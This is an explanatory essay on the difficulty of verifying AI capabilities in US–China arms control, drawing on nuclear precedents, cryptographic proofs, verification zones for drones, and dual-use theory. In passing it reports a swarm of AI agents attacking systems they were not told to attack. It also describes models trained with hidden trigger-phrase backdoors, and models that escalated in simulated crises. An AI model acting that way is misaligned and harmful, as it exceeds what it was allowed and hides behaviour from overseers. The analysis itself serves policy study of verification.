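# Why AI Capabilities Are Hard to Verify and How Rivals Come to Be Overestimated

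## What verification means and what there is to verify in AI

In arms control, verification means checking that a state is doing what it says or has agreed to do, using evidence that the state cannot easily fake. Governments developed the practice for nuclear weapons, and researchers now ask whether it can work for artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China are the main rivals. In September 2026 the question became part of a public quarrel over whether to slow AI down.

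The quarrel began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argued that AI had started to speed up its own development. He also argued that a recent incident showed what could go wrong, after a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development, according to the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

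David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House "AI czar" until May 2026, objected on Fox News. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China. The Associated Press quoted him in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), published a week before a planned meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Sacks contrasted China with the Soviet Union, whose nuclear promises the United States had been able to check.

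That sentence makes one claim about what China intends and another about what the United States could find out. The second is stronger because it would hold even if China kept its word, since China would have no way to show that it had. Justifying a refusal also requires a premise about what the United States stands to lose. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, describe the fear around Trump that China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States. Sacks does not object to slowing down as such. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. In May he had favoured opening talks with China, though he expected little from them, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

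Demands for proof also come from China. The Associated Press quotes a Chinese account linked to state media as saying that substantive talks must wait until the United States shows that safety rules bind its own companies.

### Checking an agreement

Software engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a program meets its specification, either by testing it or by proving mathematically that it cannot misbehave in some stated way. They have the code in front of them, and its author usually wants the errors found. An arms control inspector, by contrast, may face a host who owns the evidence, wants to hide part of it and has a state's resources for doing so. Even a flawless proof that one Chinese model is safe would not show Washington whether a second model existed elsewhere.

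Amodei's embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between. They would check whether a company keeps its promises, which is verification in the arms control sense, but they would enter by invitation and could report only on the company that invited them.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the aim of verification as catching violations quickly and with a high enough probability to deter them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites worldwide, aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive materials from the facilities it knows about. Since verification does not offer certainty, "we can't verify" has to mean "we can't verify well enough", and how much is enough depends on the damage a missed violation would do.

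The early American and Soviet limits on missiles relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without the other side's help. Missile silos are large and don't move, so satellites can count them, and the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Later treaties added declarations and on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility with the host's consent. Each government reported how many missiles it kept at each base, and the other sent inspectors to check, often with just a tape measure.

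Declarations help even when the state making them is lying. Baker explains that if Russia reports only a national total, an inspector must know about most of the country's bases to show that the total is false, whereas a visit to a single base may be enough to disprove a base-by-base report.

For states that have promised never to build a bomb, inspectors instead account for nuclear material. Weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to get, and both metals are rare and radioactive. If the IAEA can locate all of a country's stock, it can conclude that none has gone into weapons. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. But inspectors who audit declared sites learn little about secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s by using undeclared sites. Governments then pressed the agency to widen its search.

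### The parts of an AI programme

Four terms are needed to discuss what the AI counterpart of a silo or a kilogram of plutonium might be. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations. For the largest models, it comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. During a training run, those chips process data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the trained model. Inference is running that model to get answers or actions.

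Making the file takes an industrial plant, but copying it takes only a storage drive or a network connection. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, discusses the resulting risk of theft in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He judges the leading companies far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their technology. A state that did steal it could skip much of the training and would be limited mainly by the compute it had for adapting and running what it took.

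An agreement might regulate any of these parts. It might set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a state must declare a run, accept monitoring of it or forbid it. Baker gives two other rules as examples. One would require developers to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattack passed a set score. The other would require them to train models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. An inspector would need chip records to check the threshold, access to the model to check the cyberattack rule, and some knowledge of which models an army had installed and how developers had trained them to check the weapons rule.

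### Four questions about a rival

An outsider may want to know whether a programme exists, how large it is, what its models can do, and what the armed forces can do with them. People who say that AI can or cannot be verified often have only one of these in mind.

In Iraq, the hard question was whether weapons of mass destruction existed. For AI in general, existence looks easy to establish, since Chinese companies release models that American firms use. More specific activities can still be hidden, such as an undeclared second effort or a forbidden training run at an undisclosed site.

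Size is a matter of chips, buildings and electricity, and Sacks was once quite confident that the location of chips could be checked. In TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*, he dismisses the idea that smugglers could carry off AI chips in a briefcase, since the chips sit in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He thought it "very easy" to check that they were in the right place. He was talking about smuggling, not a treaty, and confirming that a rack is where its owner says is much easier than finding one its owner is hiding. Still, a promise about where chips are is a commitment about AI, so his remark is hard to reconcile with the view that no such commitment could ever be checked.

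On the same occasion, Sacks put China three to six months behind the United States. That is an estimate of what models can do, which nobody can determine by counting server racks. Compute is only a rough guide, because better training methods get more out of the same chips, and those methods vary by year and laboratory. Outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it.

To use an AI model, a military has to connect it to sensors and weapons, train officers to work with it and persuade commanders to rely on it. A country could therefore have excellent models that its army barely uses, or ordinary models that its army uses very well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advise governments to stop thinking of AI as a stand-alone superweapon and to treat it as something that improves other systems.

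These distinctions bear on what Amodei thinks the two governments might agree to. The Associated Press lists his proposals from easiest to hardest to agree on: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing models before release, and a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves. The order might be different if the proposals were ranked by how easy they are to check. Few governments would object to a ban on AI-designed pathogens, but a violator might need only a copy of a capable model and a private laboratory, with no large training run for anyone to notice.

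### Dual use and the security dilemma

AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. So is nuclear technology, since engineers can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material. AI is also a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, spreads through most of an economy and improves the work it is used for. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a drone network that monitors crops and could, with small changes, scout a battlefield. They conclude that any inspection thorough enough to distinguish civilian from military use would expose secrets that no state will reveal.

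That difficulty worsens an older problem in international politics, the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it this way: much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whether or not Britain meant it as a threat.

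Jervis also reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but that if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He concluded that Britain should build. The memorandum does not mention the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

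The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Two states each choose to hold back or to race. Write CC for the value to one state of both holding back, DD for both racing, DC for racing while the rival holds back, and CD for holding back while the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then restraint is the better choice when

p × (CC − DC) > (1 − p) × (DD − CD).

In the game Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best. If each side values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 1, restraint is the better choice when the rival is more likely than not to hold back. If being cheated would be a catastrophe, valued at −7 instead of 1, the chance that the rival holds back must exceed nine in ten, although neither side has become any greedier. Jervis held that this fear of being exploited drives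 the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to race alone, and restraint is never the better choice in a single round. It can be if the game goes on indefinitely, but only if each side can see what the other did last time.

Verification changes both sides of the inequality. A rival who expects to be caught is less likely to cheat, which raises p. A state that learns of cheating early can respond before it falls far behind, which makes CD less bad. If there is no verification and the loser of an AI race loses nearly everything, the formula gives Sacks's answer.

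Jervis named two conditions that ease the security dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. General-purpose software meets the second condition poorly, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether AI can be verified. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, checks built around AI chips would face no worse obstacles than nuclear inspectors overcame. Amodo likewise argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that technical tools could let the two countries slow down without naive trust, and IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare such measures. Vaynman and Volpe think attempts to control AI itself are doomed and want states to work on keeping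 military systems recognisable. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI falls between these positions. He expects a disaster to push Trump and Xi towards a deal, but told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify one with confidence does not exist today, which Sacks also believes, though he draws a different conclusion from it.

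The second dispute is about what happens when nobody can check. A common argument is that opacity, meaning that outsiders cannot observe a state's capabilities well, makes states overestimate their rivals and race against an exaggerated threat. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, comes close to this argument in the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She writes that AI has no equivalent of missile counts, and that states "assume the worst" when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same volume, doubt that AI is so opaque. They expect companies to keep publicising their breakthroughs, though they concede that a visible commercial industry could hide military work. The inequality above does not depend on any mistake about the rival's strength. A state can judge quite accurately what a rival has now and still race because it fears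 what the rival might do next. Opacity may also lead a state to miss a real advance.

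## Why satellites and inspectors learn little about software

The technical case for Sacks's "we can't verify" starts from the fact that an AI model is much easier to hide and move than a missile silo. A silo is a concrete shaft tens of metres deep that takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph its lid in the same place a year later. A large AI model may have a trillion weights (also called parameters), which take up one terabyte at one byte each. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit network connection can carry it to another city in under fifteen minutes.

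Copying also defeats the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors depend on. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, an inspector can find the shortfall by weighing what is left, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The only trace might be an entry in access logs kept by the state under inspection.

A stolen or hidden copy of a model is useless without chips to run it on, but it may not need many. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that anyone can download, ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips, about what one server holds. Training such a model or serving millions of users takes far more hardware, and satellites may well find the buildings that house it, but they are unlikely to find one server in an office basement.

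### What a fingerprint can prove

Inspectors can at least check that a file is the one a state declared. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how they can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. In the study's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the text or, in practice, find a second text that produces the same string.

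A developer could therefore give inspectors the hash of a model while keeping the model secret. If the inspectors later hash the file in a data centre and get the same string, they know it is the same file.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its collaborators released in November 2026, extends the idea from files to answers. The operator first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For Llama 4 Maverick, this takes about 39 minutes. The operator can then attach a proof to any reply showing that those weights produced it. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, takes about 17 seconds to check, according to Help Net Security. An outside evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that the model it tested is the one the operator is running. But producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much chip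 time as producing the replies, so an operator could realistically prove only a sample. The developers warn that the published paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

Both methods apply to a model that inspectors already know about. Every check on it can succeed while a second, undeclared model runs elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search every computer that might hold one, including computers they have not been told about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is broadly hopeful about verification, acknowledges that some checks would miss large deployments that a state hides from the public, such as disinformation farms or cyberattack operations.

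Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, face the same difficulty when they consider how to monitor every running copy of a model. They think the most promising approach is to secure a data centre so tightly that the weights cannot leave, and then monitor it. That might work for a model whose developer accepted the controls before training began, but it would not cover copies made before the inspectors arrived.

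A fingerprint is also only as trustworthy as the device that reports it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a chip security component, that could let it run unverified firmware.

### Reading the weights

Suppose the inspectors have the right file and permission to read every number in it. Nuclear inspectors solved a problem that looks similar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control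 to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that such measurements worked because trained experts on either side could check them against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would detect a harmful AI model before it did harm.

An expert can follow a conventional program because a person wrote each instruction. A line in a drone's software might make it return home when its fuel falls below 10%. A model's weights contain no such line for designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a single weight can affect many unrelated answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break models into parts people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. A treaty between hostile governments would need evidence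 that convinced both sides' experts.

People learn what a model does mainly by running it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues gave five language models the role of national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The weights of one of them, Llama-2-Chat, were public, but the researchers still had to run the simulation to see how it would behave.

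AI has recently made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software, which might seem to offer a way around this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* says Claude started from existing tests that feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned those tests into exact mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program checked each proof. One bug the work uncovered, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and had been missed by ordinary testing for years.

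The method works only if someone can write down exactly what the software should do, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*. "Never write outside the memory set aside for this program" is easy to state exactly, but "Never help with a cyberattack" is hard because a defender may ask for the same analysis as an attacker. A government could choose an approximate specification and have a machine prove that the software meets it, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. For neural networks such as these models, it may be unclear what "correct" means, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes.

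Researchers use different tools to prove properties of neural networks. They hold a competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises its latest round. Most of this research has dealt with local robustness, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). A network is locally robust around a given photograph if no sufficiently small change to the pixels changes its answer. That guarantee is useful for a camera that reads road signs, but a treaty on dangerous models would need one that covered every input.

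Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, show how quickly that becomes hopeless by brute force. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are

Vⁿ

possible inputs of n tokens. A verifier who can only enter inputs and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try all of them, since the one left out may be the one that sets off the forbidden behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts just ten tokens long. A host who wanted to cheat could exploit this by training a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Help Net Security compares the general problem to a logic bomb, malicious code that lies dormant until its trigger arrives.

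An inspector who has the weights could, at least in principle, do better than trial and error by reasoning about the model's structure. Agarwal and colleagues made some progress on this by converting a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, into a simpler kind of machine that mathematicians know how to analyse. But the simpler machine only approximates the original, and the models that governments worry about have many layers.

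Proving things about the ordinary software around a model would not help either. Engineers might prove that the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic never crashes, but the proof would hold for a harmless model or a dangerous one, because it does not depend on the values of the weights.

### Two identical drones

Weapons pose this difficulty even when their AI is small. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and missile, yet one flies to a target its operator has picked and fires only on the operator's order, while the other picks targets and fires without asking. The difference may be a single software setting that makes the drone wait for approval. Neither a satellite photograph nor an inspector walking around the drones would reveal it.

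An inspector who reads a drone's software learns how the drone works that day, but the owner can install a different version as soon as the inspector leaves. Replacing destroyed missiles takes a factory and a good deal of time, whereas a state that has switched off its drones' autonomy can restore it with an update.

Mittelsteadt gives three reasons why people dismiss inspections of such systems: AI software is too complex for inspectors to understand, it runs without visible signs, and states keep it secret. Many experts had concluded that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's code, since an AI program that controlled the trigger could be in any part they had not read. No military is likely to allow that.

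### Mittelsteadt's verification zones

Mittelsteadt replies that inspectors don't need to examine most of the code. A drone has subsystems for functions such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and an operating system that coordinates them. If the rule is that a human must decide when to use force, the only thing inspectors need to know about the navigation AI is that it cannot fire the missile.

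The procedure begins with governments negotiating which function must stay in human hands and which subsystem carries it out. The owner makes that subsystem a "verification zone", open to inspectors, and keeps secret technology out of its design. The rest of the drone, including the operating system, can be a "quarantine zone", which inspectors never enter and assume contains AI.

The inspectors then check the firing subsystem for AI and trace every route by which a command can reach it. The drone fails if any firing command can come from a quarantine zone, because an AI might have sent it. It passes if firing commands can come only from a source that the inspectors can examine and trace to a human.

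For this to work, the owner has to separate the zones. The owner could leave out any physical connection between them, or make all commands pass through a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts some and blocks the rest. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but stop it from sending the order to fire. Inspectors would need to read only the checkpoint, which could be simple enough for them to understand.

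This replaces the question of whether an AI would ever decide to kill someone, which nobody can settle by reading the weights, with the question of whether a fire command can get through without an operator's code. The second question concerns a small piece of ordinary software and has an exact answer, so machine-checked proofs could be useful here after all. According to RBC-Ukraine, however, Anthropic's proofs so far cover only single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a modelled version of the Linux operating system. A weapon's control system may be much more complicated.

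Governments that refuse to show any code could let inspectors look for AI chips instead. If a weapon's firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to a subsystem that does, AI probably does not control the firing. Mittelsteadt considers this only a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly, and a small drone may not need anything faster.

Three further tools address the update after the inspection:

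| Tool | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one later, or a device on the drone broadcasts the hash regularly | A harmless repair changes the hash as completely as a forbidden function does |
| Obfuscation | The owner scrambles the code so that it still runs but nobody can read it, and inspectors compare old and new versions | In 2021, attackers could undo the best methods with about a day's work |
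| Radiation monitoring | A sensor learns the electromagnetic signals that the approved code gives off and reports unfamiliar ones | Worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the signals |

Hashing is the most mature of these, but armed forces update software frequently, and each update would require either another inspection or some trust. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a method similar to radiation monitoring detected injected malware more than 99 percent of the time. But that experiment looked for an intruder's code, whereas a government that wanted to fool a sensor on its own drone would have the drone, the sensor and plenty of time to practise. Mittelsteadt says that researchers still have to study how well radiation monitoring works on machine learning, whose signals may vary with the data it processes.

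Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the zones have drawbacks. Manufacturers would have to redesign today's weapons because their subsystems are tightly interconnected, and the checkpoints might slow the weapons down. Showing foreigners part of the code could also help them hack it. Mittelsteadt describes the whole scheme as a starting point for engineers and thinks it would have to come in gradually, with new generations of weapons.

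An inspector can trace a drone's fire command back to its antenna, but it is harder to verify that a person sent the command, because a computer at the ground station can send the same signal. The verification zone therefore has to include the ground station and every system that can issue commands through it. Even then, an operator who spends only a few seconds approving each target on a long AI-selected list would satisfy the inspectors. The scheme can show that a person has to approve each target, but most advocates of human control want more than that.

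It also covers only the drones that the owner presents. It is little use for a general-purpose language model, because the abilities to write poetry and to plan a cyberattack are in the same set of numbers, so no one can separate them.

### Proposals since 2021

Later work has paid more attention to these large models. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart examined how states might locate AI chips, show that known chips were not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a test of a model was authentic. For the last goal, which concerns the software itself, they suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. This could show that the tested model was the one in use, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. FlashProve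 now does a similar job with cryptography, though it requires the additional computing already described.

They also suggest having an AI system inspect on both governments' behalf. It could examine all the secret material and report only whether the other side had complied. But both governments would first have to trust the inspecting model, and neither could establish that it was honest by reading its weights. Scher and Thiergart recognise that the idea depends on favourable advances in AI.

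Overall, they still expect that states with enough political will could verify many agreements, because visits to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them.

At a major machine learning conference in 2026, Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States called for AI researchers to help lead that research. They argue that diplomats and weapons experts cannot do it alone because no one has defined the dangerous capabilities that a treaty on military AI would prohibit. They propose that governments agree on definitions and on which parts of a system to share with inspectors, such as weights, code, training data and logs. Until those definitions exist, they want humans to stay in control of military systems, a rule that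 verification zones could partly check.

They also suggest monitoring the compute that goes into military AI. This suggestion rests on the hypothesis, which they want researchers to test, that compute is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally. That may be true for models that plan campaigns or advise commanders. It seems less likely for the two drones, since removing the step that waits for approval requires no training.

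The proposal is a research agenda and contains no method that an inspector could use now. Fujimoto and Benz also note that decades of negotiation have failed to give the Biological Weapons Convention a formal verification system, and they expect military AI to be harder still. They write that persuading every country with advanced military AI to open it up "seems like an insurmountable hurdle" at present.

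## Why inspecting dual-use technology reveals too much

Even a perfect inspection method would need the host government's permission, and a government that is keeping its promises may still refuse. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides disagreed about other things too, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, but the number of inspections mattered because each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the only kind that required inspectors.

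Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most efforts to limit weapons fail because inspections reveal too much. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often avoid the expense of an arms race by negotiating much the same balance of power. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in to show that it isn't cheating. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

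### Enough access, and too much

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model with two states, a host that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to catch it. Let t be the chance that the rival detects secret arming in a given period. More access raises t. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the host will keep to a deal when

(λ + t(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, G is what success would be worth to the host compared with being punished, and k is the programme's cost. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the rival can offer up to S as a reward for compliance. The host loses the reward if the programme fails and the rival detects it, or if the programme succeeds, since the new weapons then become obvious.

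Suppose that λ is 0.2, k is 1, S is 10, and G, the state's potential gain from cheating, is 40. The rival then needs at least a 62.5 percent chance of detecting cheating. If G rises to 45, the rival needs at least a 75 percent chance. The rival therefore needs more access when the state could gain more by cheating, because it must be more likely to detect it.

There is also an upper limit. As access increases, the rival learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If t-min is the least access that would deter cheating and t-max is the most that the host can safely allow, a deal based on inspections is possible only when

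t-min ≤ t-max.

If the rival's own satellites and spies already provide t-min, the least transparency it would accept, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. In the test-ban talks, roughly speaking, Washington would accept no fewer than seven inspection visits and Moscow would allow no more than three.

In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether the host is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. If that is right, Sacks's "we don't have trust" is not enough to rule out an agreement with China. The obstacle would have to be the other things inspectors would learn.

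Nobody can measure the two limits directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer them largely from what officials wrote and said at the time. Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was encouraging coups against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States might therefore have helped his enemies kill him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

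A country may need to hide its weaknesses as much as its strengths. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it depended on other countries not finding out.

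Negotiators can move the upper limit by redesigning the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty instead combined limited visits with a sensor that could identify the banned missiles without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Researchers are now looking for similar ways to limit what inspectors would learn about AI.

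### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form. It is high when the two forms look different, come from different production lines and appear in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. Low distinguishability raises t-min because inspectors have to look more closely.

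Integration is how widely a technology is spread through a country's economy and armed forces. High integration lowers t-max, because an inspector who examines one use learns about many others. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making armed ones. They might learn how the company builds its power systems, how many military drones the country could produce in a war, and which buildings to bomb to stop that production.

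The two properties give four combinations:

| | Military form easy to distinguish | Military form hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Outsiders can identify them, and inspections reveal little else. | Nuclear material. Inspectors must look closely, but they learn little about other forces. |
| **High integration** | Warships and aircraft. Inspections could reveal a great deal, but states can often manage with few or none. | The "dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, cyber tools, and, by extension, AI. Adequate inspections would reveal too much. |

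Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on 24 weapon technologies, mostly from roughly the past 150 years. Five of these changed position over time, which makes 29 episodes. They coded each episode for both properties, then looked at whether states had reached agreements and what obstacles they had faced. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

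Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. Governments considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons but agreed on none. They also reached no agreement on motor vehicles, but Vaynman and Volpe list no attempt at one, so it is unclear how much that case proves. In the fifth episode, biotechnology, states reached an agreement but could not add a way to verify it. The dead zone is a plausible pattern, but it rests on few cases, and Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory, coded those cases themselves.

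### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it with a large secret programme. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

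A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley points out, and the organisms are microscopic. A vaccine plant that spends a few weeks growing anthrax may look the same from the outside as it does the rest of the year. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to go inside, and probably take samples and read production records. But the plant may also contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons, and its owner would not want a competitor's government to see them. At laboratories that work on defences against biological attack, inspectors might also learn which diseases a country is not ready for.

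American officials objected that the draft would not give them confidence that other states were complying, and that it would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the proposed visits fell short of t-min and still went beyond t-max.

The theory does not explain everything that went wrong. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The first two were about what inspectors would see, but the third was about which countries could buy equipment, and it would have divided the negotiators even if inspections had revealed nothing. Daley concludes that the technology made the politics harder, which seems about right.

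Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same ratings. For both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and there are few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place only biological weapons in the dead zone, on the ground that chemical weapons had just a niche role in armed forces, even though their ratings imply the same of biological weapons. In 1993, governments agreed on a Chemical Weapons Convention with intrusive inspections, after chemical companies had pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. If two technologies with the same ratings can end up with such different treaties, the ratings are not enough to determine what is possible for a third.

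### Why an "IAEA for AI" might fail

AI was not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe explain in their appendix that they left out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity and satellite navigation. They did give trial ratings to some of the excluded technologies, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they warned that counting such cases would exaggerate the effect of technology, because governments had never had much reason to limit these technologies. Placing AI in the dead zone is therefore a prediction from the theory that none of the 29 episodes tests directly.

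Vaynman and Volpe make that prediction firmly in their 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calling proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed". They think the IAEA itself can work because nuclear technology is isolated, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about exposing the rest of their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

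To find out whether a state was using an AI model for military purposes, an inspector might need to see the model's algorithms, its training data and how the state had deployed it. The same model might run a company's customer service and an army's supply planning, so a weakness found in one use could be exploited in the other. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect states to refuse such inspections.

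Their argument is most convincing for agreements about a model's purpose. It is less convincing for compute thresholds, which inspectors could try to check without knowing that purpose. Daley accordingly places large training clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is much easier to find than a fermenter growing a prohibited organism.

But Daley suggests that even chip records could show inspectors how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training. The host must also consider that a rival might use better AI to extract more from the records years later.

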